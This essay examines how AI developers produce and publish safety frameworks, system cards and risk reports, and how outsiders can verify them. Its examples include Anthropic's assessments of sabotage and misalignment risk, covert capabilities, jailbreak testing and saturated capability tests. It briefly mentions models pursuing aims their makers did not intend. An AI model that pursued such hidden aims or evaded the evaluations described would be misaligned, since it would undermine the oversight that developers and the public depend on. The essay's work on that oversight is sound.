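# Internal learning and external verification in AI developers' published safety reports

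## What AI developers report about safety, and what checking a report involves

Companies that build large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test them for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour and weak safeguards. Staff write up the results so that the company can decide whether to release a model, restrict it or keep training it. The companies publish versions of many of these documents, which customers, researchers, journalists and governments read to judge how dangerous the models are and how well the developers control them. Most of the evidence comes from the developers themselves, so outsiders who want to rely on it need to know what each document is for and what it would take to find a mistake in it.

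### The documents

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when they appear. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the governance research institute GovAI, credits Anthropic with the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Such a policy relies mainly on thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk that call for a stated response. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy chemical or biological weapons. The response includes classifiers (programs that screen a model's conversations and block dangerous ones) and measures against theft of the model. At Anthropic, the chief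 executive and a designated officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. The policy's readers are the staff who must follow it and outsiders who want to know what the company has promised.

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe the model's tests, results and safeguards. Google calls it a model card. The developer's staff write it around the time of the release decision, and its contents vary a good deal. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, reports tests for harmful answers, hallucinations, bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), along with a campaign in which outside experts attacked the model. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added tests of cybersecurity skill, a long assessment of whether the model pursues aims its makers did not intend, and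 an assessment of the model's welfare.

System cards describe a model at launch. OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page opened on May 14, 2025, gives scores for several models and is updated over time. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes OpenAI as saying that the same results appear in its system cards and that the company uses them internally as "one part of our decision-making about model safety and deployment". The hub therefore shows some of the results behind a decision but not the deliberation. OpenAI calls the page a "snapshot", according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, and refers readers to the system cards for more. Tom's Guide noted that developers sometimes published such reports months after a launch or not at all.

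In a risk report, a developer does more than list test results; it argues for an estimate of the risk from its models and practices. The report also addresses a wider decision, which is whether the company should continue developing and deploying models at all, given everything it currently runs. Anthropic's policy requires these reports.

### Where the demand for checkable claims came from

In April 2020, a large group from universities, research institutes and companies, including OpenAI, published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), a report on how outsiders could test AI developers' claims. The group objected that more than 80 organisations had by then issued ethics principles, but the principles were non-binding and outsiders usually could not tell whether a company followed them. They drew a comparison with flying, where passengers trust an aircraft because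 of the rules, institutions and engineering practice around it, and the manufacturer's publicity has little to do with that trust.

The group's remedy was the verifiable claim, a statement that could be false and that people can offer evidence for or against. Similarly, a claim is checkable if a reader or an appointed reviewer could find out that it is wrong. OpenAI listed the group's ten mechanisms for supporting such claims in its summary and promised to look at adopting several. They ranged from outside auditing and incident sharing to secure hardware. On auditing, the group asked only for a task force to study how to conduct and fund it. The group also sketched four forms of auditing, including internal auditing followed by publication of some of the results. Today's risk reports are fairly close to that form, which involves outsiders the least. The group acknowledged that some important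 claims cannot be verified at all.

Six years later, Brundage made a similar complaint with Dreksler and other colleagues in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They found that most outside assessment of AI companies still relied on public information and public products. When developers gave outsiders more, they did so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely saw.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

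People often use these three words as if they meant the same thing. Suppose a developer claims that its filter stops at least 95% of requests for help with biological weapons.

To find this out, the developer's staff write 1,000 such requests, send them to the model and count how many the filter stops. This is an evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well a safeguard works. In the 2026 auditing paper, Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly to mean any analysis of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. If the filter stops 980 of the 1,000 requests, the true share of such requests that get through is probably between 1% and 3%, so the claim looks well supported.

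Verification is a check, by someone independent of the author, of whether a stated claim is accurate. An outside reviewer might recount the 1,000 transcripts and rerun some of the requests. Testing by an outsider is not always verification, however. If an outside laboratory wrote 1,000 requests of its own and the filter stopped 960, the laboratory would have carried out a second evaluation. The result would be relevant to the claim but would not show whether the developer counted correctly. OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's Claude models were also evaluations, even though a competitor ran them.

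Outside assessors can also check a developer's claims without running new tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes a case in which the company asked assessors to confirm its claims by reviewing its methods and evidence. The assessors probably could not have learned much about worst-case behaviour by running their own tests, but they pointed out gaps that mattered to the decision. OpenAI hopes to extend this approach to other cases where outsiders lack the access or infrastructure to run tests.

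An audit verifies claims and also assesses practices against a standard, using non-public information. An auditor of the filter would check the count, but also whether the filter runs on every route into the model, who can switch it off, whether anyone would notice, and whether the testing meets a written standard that the developer didn't create just for that purpose. Audits can differ greatly in how much confidence they justify, so the 2026 paper grades them by assurance level.

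### Three questions for a checker

A reviewer checking the claim about the filter could be asking whether the data are as reported, whether the data support the conclusion, or whether the conclusion is true. These questions can have different answers, as small changes to the invented case show.

Suppose the developer publishes the conclusion that fewer than 5 in 100 dangerous requests get past its filter, in any language and on any of its products. Its staff have tested it in thirty languages and on every product on the company's list.

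Suppose first that someone copied a figure wrongly, so the published table lists 980 requests stopped by the filter when the test log records 970. The reported data are wrong, but 970 supports the conclusion nearly as well as 980 does. If the filter is also that good everywhere, the conclusion is both supported and true.

Now suppose that the table matches the log exactly, but the staff wrote all 1,000 requests in English and tried them on only one product. The filter happens to work just as well in Swahili and on every other product. The developer has reported honestly and reached a true conclusion, but the data do not support it, so someone who relied on this report would have been right only by luck.

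Or suppose that the table matches the log and the tests cover all thirty languages and every product on the list, but the list omits a tool that the company's contractors use. The filter is off on that tool, so the conclusion is false. A careful expert unaware of the omission would still accept it, because the data are reported accurately and support the conclusion about as well as test data can. This can happen because good evidence makes a claim likely without guaranteeing it.

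Something like the last version has happened. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its classifiers for biological weapons had been off for 11 months on exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded the verdict it had published in February (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Comparing February's test scores with the test logs presumably would not have revealed that the classifiers were off.

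Accurate test scores can also become weaker evidence for a safety assessment. Anthropic's August report covers an unreleased system called Model 2. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reports that the company said it was less confident in its assessment of that model than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". When an old model and a new one both score near the top of a test, readers can't tell from the scores how much stronger the new one is.

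One result from OpenAI's tests of Claude is harder to classify. OpenAI found that in one jailbreak scenario the Claude models did as well as its own o3 model once it allowed for mistakes by the auto-grader, a program that marks the answers. The uncorrected scores could have matched the log exactly and still been wrong, because the log recorded the auto-grader's mistakes. It seems best to treat this as a failure of support, since finding the mistakes would have required reading the answers, not just recounting the marks.

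Checking whether the data are as reported requires the underlying records. An expert can often judge from the report alone whether the data support the conclusion, provided the developer has described its methods in enough detail. Whether the conclusion is true is the hardest to establish, because that usually takes evidence from outside the report, which may come from new tests, an incident or the passage of time. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), three reviewers at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, worked solely from Anthropic's internal report. They could judge its reasoning but had no independent way to compare its figures with the records.

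### What exists in late 2026

Anthropic published risk reports before its policy required them. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the company's deployed models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and a review by METR. A similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 followed on February 10, 2026. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy made risk reports a standing requirement, according to Anthropic's log of policy versions (Anthropic, 2026).

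These details come from version 3.4, in force from July 8, 2026. Anthropic commits to publishing a new report every three to six months, describing the company as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The report must cover every publicly deployed model, plus any internal model that the company judges to pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. For each kind of threat, Anthropic must set out its evidence, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also review its previous report and disclose noteworthy cases where its practice departed from what it had described.

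Anthropic's specialists draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide what it means for development and deployment. Their decision goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and the public gets a redacted version in which Anthropic has to acknowledge each redaction. People looking for their own mistakes and people judging the company therefore use the same document, and those uses can conflict.

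Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) runs to 186 pages, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to it on the forum LessWrong. The report makes eight numbered claims about the danger of misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that its modelling of the threats is sufficient. Separating the claims makes it easier to object, because a critic can accept the first and reject the second. System cards now draw on these reports. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, and referred readers to the August report for the reasons.

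The closest counterparts from other developers each cover a single model. OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to a model and publishes the outcome in the system card. Under the April 2025 version of that framework, staff also prepare internal reports on capabilities and safeguards, which an internal advisory group reviews before the company's leaders make a decision. In November 2025, Google DeepMind published a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro that compares the model's test results with the company's Frontier Safety Framework.

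The difference in timing matters when a developer stops releasing models, because it then has no launch to write a system card for but still has a report due every three to six months. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30, 2026, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models.

GovAI welcomed the risk reports and hoped other companies would adopt them, but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers, who would read a nearly unredacted text and publish their comments. It requires this full review only when a report covers models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and is also so heavily redacted that the public can't meaningfully assess its conclusions. The Trust can require an outside review at other times, but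 that review may be private and may cover only some sections.

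## Reporting to learn and reporting to be held to account

A report serves learning when its author uses it to find mistakes and make better decisions. It serves accountability when other people use it to judge the author and respond, for instance by withdrawing their money or changing a rule. Aid agencies and charities have argued for decades over whether one document can do both. In aviation, the US government has separate systems for the two.

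### Evaluation in aid and charities

Governments that give foreign aid agree on common standards through the OECD's Development Assistance Committee. In 1991 the committee adopted principles for evaluating aid, which the OECD's *Evaluating Development Co-operation* summarises. Under these principles, an evaluation should use lessons from past work to improve future aid and "provide a basis for accountability, including the provision of information to the public".

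The committee knew that people judge their own work kindly, so its principles recommend separating evaluators from the managers who plan and deliver aid, for example in a central unit that reports to the minister or the board. The principles also recommend that evaluators report failures as well as successes. Standards the committee endorsed in 2010 let members of an evaluation team dissociate themselves from judgements they disagree with. If the people concerned dispute an interpretation, the evaluators print their comments word for word.

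Anthropic's risk reports don't meet the principle of separation, because the company's own staff write and approve them. In the committee's terms, they would be self-evaluations, though they reach the top of the organisation.

World Bank staff have long assessed and rated their own projects, and the bank's Independent Evaluation Group then validates the ratings. In 2016, the group's *Behind the Mirror* found that staff mostly complied with the requirements, but that the system mainly served results reporting and accountability and did little for learning. According to the group's *Evaluation Scope and Evidence Base*, most staff did not regard the system as a source of timely, credible information, and they approached it with a "compliance mindset" that harmed candour. The group's *Learning from Evaluation* mentions late reports, weak evidence and the distraction of ratings, but its ultimate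 explanation is that "learning has taken a backseat to accountability". Because the group validates the ratings, it was partly criticising its own work, which makes the diagnosis more believable. However, the bank did not test the diagnosis by going without ratings for a few years to see whether staff learned more.

Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit management, had made a more general argument a decade earlier. In *Accountability myopia* (Ebrahim, 2005), he disputed the assumption that more accountability is always better. He described two ways in which people are short-sighted about the accountability of charities that provide services. They treat it as a set of separate relationships, such as a charity's relationships with its donors and with government, and overlook how these affect one another. They also treat it as following rules in the short term, and overlook the longer-term social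 change that the rules should bring about. He proposed a broader idea of accountability that includes learning.

An AI developer could be short-sighted in both ways. It could write separate documents for a regulator, its customers and its board without anyone comparing them. It could also meet every deadline in its safety framework while its models became harder to control.

Guijt, another writer on evaluation, argues that people often see accountability and learning as irreconcilable because they define accountability narrowly, as reporting on deliverables fixed in advance. An AI developer that had promised only to run a list of tests could fully account for itself by showing that it ran them, and learn very little. If it had to explain what it had got wrong since its last report and what it had changed, much of its account would be about what it had learned. Anthropic's duty to review its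 previous report is of this second kind.

Better definitions may not be enough when admitting failure costs money. Devex's *Are development organizations failing to learn from failure* describes Admitting Failure, a website where charities could publish accounts of their failed projects for others to learn from. People in the sector praised it, but its founder said it failed because too few organisations dared to contribute. Donors often look at a charity's record when deciding whether to renew its funding, so a charity that published an honest account took a risk that its silent competitors avoided. An AI developer that publishes a frank risk report while its competitors publish little takes a similar risk.

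### Confidential reports and public investigations in aviation

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain on the same approach, but the warning had not reached the TWA pilots. The United States now handles near misses very differently from crashes.

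The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. It is a federal agency independent of the airlines and of their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its investigators can examine the wreckage, flight recorders and maintenance records, and question the people involved. They publish a report that names the airline, gives a probable cause and recommends changes. The Board doesn't decide who should pay, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, but anyone can read what the airline and the regulator did wrong.

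A near miss may leave no evidence except what the crew remembers, so someone has to report it. In 1975 the FAA started a programme to collect such reports and received none in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The pilots' union told the FAA that the system would not work if the FAA itself received the reports, and proposed that the space agency NASA collect them instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976.

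A pilot or air traffic controller who has made or seen a mistake can report it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA removes the names of people and companies. According to NASA's *Program Briefing*, staff then alert whoever can correct the problem, publish lessons in a newsletter and keep a public database. Under a federal rule quoted by NASA (2016), the FAA will not use the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the programme excludes. NASA (2017) calls ASRS a "Reporting System for Learning" and says it is not for accountability or enforcement.

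This protection limits what outsiders can find out. A reader of the database may discover that crews keep misreading a certain chart, but not which airline trains its crews badly. The number of reports doesn't show how often the mistake happens either, because pilots choose whether to file a report.

Like an accident report, an AI risk report is public and names the company, but the company writes it about itself, as a pilot does when reporting to NASA. The company therefore has the same reasons as the pilot to keep quiet, without the anonymity or the protection from enforcement that NASA and the FAA offer.

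An AI version of ASRS might still be useful for small failures, such as a filter left off for an afternoon. But there are so few leading developers that readers could probably guess the company even with its name removed. Such a system also couldn't help a government decide whether to trust a particular developer, as the published reports are supposed to do.

### How the purposes conflict

Candour is the most obvious difficulty. An author who expects to be penalised for bad news has a reason to soften it or write nothing, as the pilots did in 1975. Possible lawsuits add to the pressure. Anthropic still published its admission that it was less sure about Model 2, although a vaguer report might have avoided the Axios headline about rising risks that followed. Accountability therefore doesn't always silence an author. This is only a partial counterexample, because one company's published admissions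 can't show how many doubts its staff left out, or what a company less committed to these reports would have written.

People judging an organisation from outside tend to prefer measures that stay the same from year to year and allow comparison across organisations, while people trying to learn often need new measures, including some that turn out not to work. If staff know that the result of an experimental test will appear in public beside a competitor's score, they may prefer the old test.

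Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made a broader argument in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). He argued that as audit spread through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s, auditors increasingly checked an organisation's systems of control, because these leave records, and spent less effort checking the work itself. Organisations responded by adopting targets and paperwork that an auditor could follow. An audit could then reassure everyone without establishing whether a hospital or school was any good. The philosopher Onora O'Neill raised a related worry in her 2002 BBC lectures, which Ebrahim discusses in *Measuring Social Change*. She argued that efforts to improve the work of doctors, teachers and police officers also had harmful effects, and called for "more intelligent forms of accountability".

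AI audits could become the kind of ritual Power described. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test its safety framework lists, on schedule and with the right signatures, even if those tests, like the ones Anthropic used on Model 2, no longer detected gains in ability. The developer would pass, and the public would learn almost nothing about the danger. But Power described a tendency, and an auditor who had to say whether the tests could have detected a dangerous model would have to examine the tests themselves. His argument seems to me more a reason to look closely at what the auditor has to check than a case against auditing.

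The two purposes also call for different timing. Managers need findings before they decide, even rough ones, while outsiders want findings that will stand up to criticism. The OECD's *Evaluation Systems in Development Co-operation 2023* (2023) describes the same tension among aid evaluators, some of whom now share preliminary results with colleagues when a decision can't wait. Early sharing can affect the final text. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office, which assesses the International Monetary Fund's work, notes that managers sometimes act on likely criticisms before an evaluation is complete. The office says this may be a good outcome but may also mute the eventual findings. If an AI developer repaired a broken filter while its staff were drafting a risk report, the models would be safer, but readers would get too favourable an impression of how the company normally runs unless the staff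 also described the old fault.

To fix a filter, engineers need the exact wording that got past it, but the same wording would help an attacker. Anthropic redacts only the public version of its reports, so its employees can learn from details that outsiders would need to check the reports' claims.

### How the purposes help each other

An author who expects a hostile reader has to state assumptions that colleagues would let pass. In the invented case of the developer whose product list omitted the contractors' tool, colleagues would probably have accepted the list because they worked from it every day. A critic might have asked who compiled it and what it left out, and an author preparing for those questions might have found the tool. Anthropic's numbered claims could help in the same way, since each one needs its own support.

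Whether this benefit outweighs the loss of candour probably depends on the arrangement. *A study of accountability in two organizational learning frameworks*, a case study of Britain's Royal Air Force, found that accountability helped one of the force's learning systems and harmed another. The study covers only one organisation, but its result counts against any general rule that accountability prevents learning.

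Outside findings can also reach managers who would not have heard them from their own staff, and outside reviews have led AI developers to change what they do. Aid agencies use a procedure called a management response to make sure that managers answer such findings. Management states whether it accepts, partly accepts or rejects each recommendation, then publishes or files an action plan listing who will do what by when. For the 2023 survey, 43 of the 46 aid organisations that answered the question told the OECD that they always require such a response.

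Managers can easily forget what they promised to do, so agencies increasingly track whether they do it. The share of agencies with a tracking system rose from 54% in 2010 to 91% in 2021. Even so, managers don't do everything they agreed to. A 2020 assessment found that managers at the Asian Development Bank had fully or largely carried out only 75% of the actions. The bank's evaluators blamed plans that were vague about the intended result and actions that didn't match the recommendations. In Britain and the Netherlands, independent evaluators report to parliament and the government has to reply formally, so the public can see which advice the government rejected.

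An AI developer could do the same with comments on a risk report. Suppose a reviewer objects that the developer tested a filter only in English. The developer could accept the criticism and name a date for tests in other languages, or reject it and explain why. In the next report, it would say whether it had done the work. Outsiders could check this without access to the model, and the staff would have a list of unfinished repairs. The procedure does nothing about faults the reviewer missed, and a developer could accept only the easy recommendations, though readers would at least see which ones it had rejected.

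### An invented example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much information a reader loses when an author is under pressure, and how much of it a check can restore. Suppose 10% of models are high-risk and the rest are low-risk, and for each model the developer reports either "low risk" or a concern.

A candid author reports "low risk" for 95% of the low-risk models and, because the tests are imperfect, for 20% of the high-risk ones. An author under pressure resolves every doubt in the company's favor and reports "low risk" for 99% of the low-risk models and 60% of the high-risk ones.

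Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model is high-risk once a reader has seen a "low risk" report. Write *H* for high risk, *L* for low risk and *r* for the report:

$$P(H \mid r) = \frac{P(r \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(r \mid H)\,P(H) + P(r \mid L)\,P(L)}$$

When the candid author reports low risk, the chance that the model is actually high-risk is (0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90), or about 2.3%. For the pressured author it is (0.60 × 0.10) / (0.60 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.90), or about 6.3%. An outside check that stops half of the pressured author's false "low risk" reports and none of the true ones would reduce the 0.60 to 0.30 and the chance to about 3.3%. The table gives the same results as counts for 1,000 models, of which 100 are high-risk.

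| Author | True "low risk" reports | False "low risk" reports | Chance of high risk after such a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Pressured | 891 | 60 | 6.3% |
| Pressured, with the check | 891 | 30 | 3.3% |

Even the pressured author's report is useful to outsiders, because without any report they would put the chance at 10%. But the company's leaders would be worse off, even with the check, if they would otherwise have received the candid report in private and publication put its author under pressure. With these numbers, the check would have to stop about 65% of the false reports for the leaders to rely on a "low risk" report as much as they could have relied on the private one.

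Outsiders usually don't know which kind of author wrote a report. After reading an unchecked "low risk" report, a reader who thought the two kinds equally likely would put the chance that the risk is high at about 4.4%.

The model leaves out a good deal. Real risk has more than two levels, and nobody knows the error rates of an actual developer's reports. Readers see reasons and test results as well as the verdict, and can sometimes tell a weak argument from a strong one. The check in the example never stops a true report or changes how the author writes, but in practice an author who expects a check may become more careful or may learn what the checker looks for. The largest omission is probably that the share of high-risk models stays fixed at 10%, when learning is meant to reduce it. If a company learned enough from candid reports to halve that share, the calculation would not include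 the benefit to public safety.

### Publishing early and improving

All of this assumes the tests are reasonably good. A candid author with poor tests can still issue many false "low risk" reports. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that developers should publish imperfect work now and keep improving it, rather than wait until the science is better.

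Karnofsky began with industries where risk assessment is mature. Nuclear regulators quantify the risk of a limited set of accidents, those that could damage the reactor core, and drug regulators ask for trials that measure effects chosen in advance. The risks from AI are broader and vaguer, and many concern systems that nobody has built yet, so there are no past incidents to count. Good answers about these risks might arrive only after dangerous systems exist, and mature practice took decades in other industries. He thought it unrealistic to hold back AI development for that long, and unappealing to let it continue without any risk management.

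He proposed instead treating risk management the way software companies treat a new product, by releasing a limited version, seeing what goes wrong and revising it. He saw this approach in the companies' "if-then commitments", meaning the thresholds and promised responses in their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind called its first framework "exploratory", OpenAI described its own risk thresholds as "speculative", and Anthropic called its commitments a "current best guess". He thought critics who complained about the lack of rigour were comparing these documents with something that didn't exist, and would do better to ask how often a company revised its framework, and whether it listed its open questions and eventually resolved them.

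Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her, and he later joined Anthropic. His argument doesn't rely on his word, but it favours companies that would rather have critics judge their progress than hold them to a fixed standard. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) gives more weight to established practice and recommends borrowing from fields such as cybersecurity and finance.

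A more serious objection is that the public may mistake a practice document for an assurance. Karnofsky nearly raised this objection when he warned practitioners not to confuse early commitments with risk management in mature industries. The staff who write the documents are likely to know the difference, but a legislator or journalist who reads in a long, formal report that a risk is "very low" may not. A nuclear regulator might use similar words after decades of work.

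The objection is stronger for risk reports than for the frameworks Karnofsky was writing about. A framework says what a company will do, and if the promise is badly designed, the company can often replace it before it matters. But people may act at once on a risk report, because it makes a claim about danger that exists now. Anthropic corrected its February verdict after finding that its biological-weapons filters were off. Karnofsky hoped for this kind of improvement, but anyone who had relied on the original verdict had a mistaken idea of the safeguards for six months.

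Karnofsky would presumably reply that without early reports there would have been no verdict to correct. That seems right, and it is a good reason to publish. But to judge how much to believe, readers need the developer to state its confidence, its untested assumptions and the mistakes it has found since its last report.

Revision also makes it harder to hold a company to its commitments, since a developer can rewrite one that it is about to miss. Outsiders therefore can't judge much from the number of revisions unless they can see what changed and why. Seeing this matters more if governments copy the companies' drafts, because a weakness that a company could have fixed in its next version would then take a new law or regulation to remove. In the 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky listed prototyping policies that regulators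 could later mandate among the ways an AI company can reduce risk. In 2024, he had suggested that lawmakers could avoid writing immature ideas into law by requiring outside audits and leaving the details to the companies.

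## How internal evidence becomes a published claim

A reader needs to know roughly how a company reached a published verdict such as "the risk is very low" to judge how far to believe it. Staff choose tests, run them, and interpret and argue about the scores. Leaders then make a decision, and someone writes an account of all this for the public. Information is lost at every step, often for ordinary reasons like cost.

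### From a choice of tests to a score

Nobody can test directly whether a model would cause a catastrophe, so staff pick tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic asked whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could automate research in fields such as robotics, energy and AI itself. Very fast progress there could upset the balance of power between countries, or speed up AI development so much that many other risks grew. Anthropic concentrated on AI research, the field its staff understood best, and treated the result as an early proxy for the other fields. Readers see only the tests that Anthropic kept, not the others its staff considered or their reasons for dropping them.

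Staff then run the tests on a particular version of a model, which may not be the version that the verdict covers. In the February report's table of biological and chemical weapons tests, several entries in the Opus 4.6 column come from other models. One is a controlled trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants using an older model, Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. Anthropic labels these results and explains that it keeps such expensive trials for weaker models, where it still has to decide which level of safeguards to apply. That seems sensible for deciding on safeguards, but a reader who wants to know how much Opus 4.6 would help an attacker gets a result for an older model, and can't ask staff who have worked with both how much they differ.

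Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort that staff put into getting a model's best performance. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for testing a variant of the model that hardly ever refuses, on the highest settings and with the best available supporting software. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, staff also equip the model with extra tools to get closer to what users may later build with it. The engineers know how long they spent on elicitation and whether the score was still rising when they stopped, but published tables seldom show either. Anthropic does mark its virology scores as the best of five attempts, so readers know that the testers allowed for some unlucky attempts.

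The developer then compares the result with a threshold, but its conclusion does not always follow from that comparison. In the trial with Opus 4, access to the model multiplied participants' scores by 2.53, short of the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as the threshold for stricter safeguards. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway because, after looking at all its tests, it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on one test of AI research ability, just above a threshold of 0.6, but Anthropic concluded that the model could not do the work of an entry-level researcher.

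Neither decision was necessarily a mistake. The 0.6 was a "rule-out" threshold. A model that scores below it presumably lacks the ability, while a model that scores above it might or might not have it. The person who designed the tests set the figure by judgement. With a score of 0.613, the choice of 0.6 rather than 0.7 matters a good deal, and Anthropic's leaders could ask that person the reason for it.

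### Who challenges the result and who decides

Before the decision, colleagues look for weaknesses in the argument. At Anthropic, an internal Stress-Testing Team reads the full text of reports on sabotage by AI models. The company also gave METR an internal review of the February report, as part of an unpublished supplement. Leaders can see from such a review which objections the drafters answered and which they left unanswered. Readers of the finished report may not be able to tell whether the team agreed on a claim or half of them disputed it.

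The three largest published frameworks divide the work differently.

| Developer and version | What staff prepare | Who reviews it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Reports on the model's capabilities and on its safeguards | An internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, with oversight by a board committee |
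| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Test results, a response plan and, for dangerous capabilities, an argument that deployment is safe enough | Corporate governance bodies, such as the company's AGI Safety Council | The same bodies, which must approve the plan and the argument |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A risk report | Internal critics and, in some cases, outside reviewers | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

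Google DeepMind's staff set "alert thresholds" low enough that a model triggers them before it reaches the dangerous level. OpenAI's staff can follow an automated test with a slower, deeper investigation if the first result looks worrying. In every case the decision-makers work for the developer, and at OpenAI they may reject the advisory group's recommendation. Developers often report the group's conclusion in a system card, but rarely who disagreed or what the leaders would have done if the release had been less urgent.

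Leaders can also lack relevant information. When Anthropic's leaders approved the February report, they didn't know that contractors were working without the biological-weapons filters. About 50,000 people could work without them, according to Constantin, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. An outsider with full access to the leaders' papers would presumably not have learned about this either.

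### Drafting, redaction and release

Drafters have to compress a lot of evidence into a few sentences, and small changes of wording can alter the claim. In the February report's overview of automated research, Anthropic describes Opus 4.6 as "far from" being able to automate the necessary work, but the detailed discussion uses the weaker phrase "not at (or very close to)" that point. In the same discussion, the company calls its evidence sufficient to consider the risk "low", and two pages later its overall assessment is "very low". People who had followed the argument from the start would know which wording was meant, but the difference can confuse outsiders. In rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger compares the two reports and writes that this rating stayed at "low", although February's summary table had "very low".

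Redaction is the most visible way information is lost between internal evidence and a published report. In its report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it redacted passages that might help people misuse models, or that might reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify revealing them. METR had seen five of the redacted passages during an earlier review.

But a company can also leave evidence out of a report, and then no redaction shows that anything is missing. In the section on automated research, METR found no redactions that Anthropic wanted it to comment on, but the section relied heavily on unpublished material, including two internal sets of tests and the questions in a staff survey. A reader who saw no redactions could wrongly conclude that the section included all the evidence.

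Publication also takes time. Anthropic (2025) focused its pilot report on the state of risk in early summer, finished the main draft on August 20, and then made further edits in response to the reviews. Meanwhile, leaders keep receiving evidence about newer models every day. By the time a report is published, it describes the company at an earlier date, and the decision it supported may already have taken effect.

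### Why judgement takes over when models pass the tests

Much of the evidence that a model is safe has come from tests it failed. If a model can't do a simple version of a dangerous task, it almost certainly can't do the real one. A pass is much harder to interpret, because the real task is longer and messier than any test.

A test becomes less useful when models can pass it without having the ability it is meant to detect. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model could replace a researcher, and has a test that models with this ability pass 95% of the time. If models without the ability pass only 10% of the time, failing the test reduces the chance from 10% to about 0.6%, which is strong reassurance. But if models have improved so much that even those without the ability pass 90% of the time, passing raises the chance only to about 10.5%, so the company learns almost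 nothing from the result.

Anthropic was close to this position with Opus 4.6. It wrote in the model's system card that the model had saturated most of its automated evaluations, or scored near the top, so "they no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 level autonomy" (quoted in lifearchitect's newsletter *The Memo*, 2026). ASL-4 (AI Safety Level 4) was Anthropic's name for its next tier of capabilities and the safeguards to go with them.

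The February risk report lists the remaining evidence. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 of 45 hard software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark. It reached or approached saturation on most tasks in one internal set of research tests and scored 0.613 on the other, as mentioned earlier. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and estimated, with low confidence, that progress had been fairly steady for a year. Except possibly for the unsolved software problems, these results give little reason to conclude that the model couldn't do a researcher's job.

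A company can write harder tests, but a realistic test of research might take weeks to run and need experts to mark it, and new models arrive every few months. Asking the staff takes less time and effort. They have seen the model attempt real work, including parts that nobody knows how to score, such as noticing that a project is going wrong.

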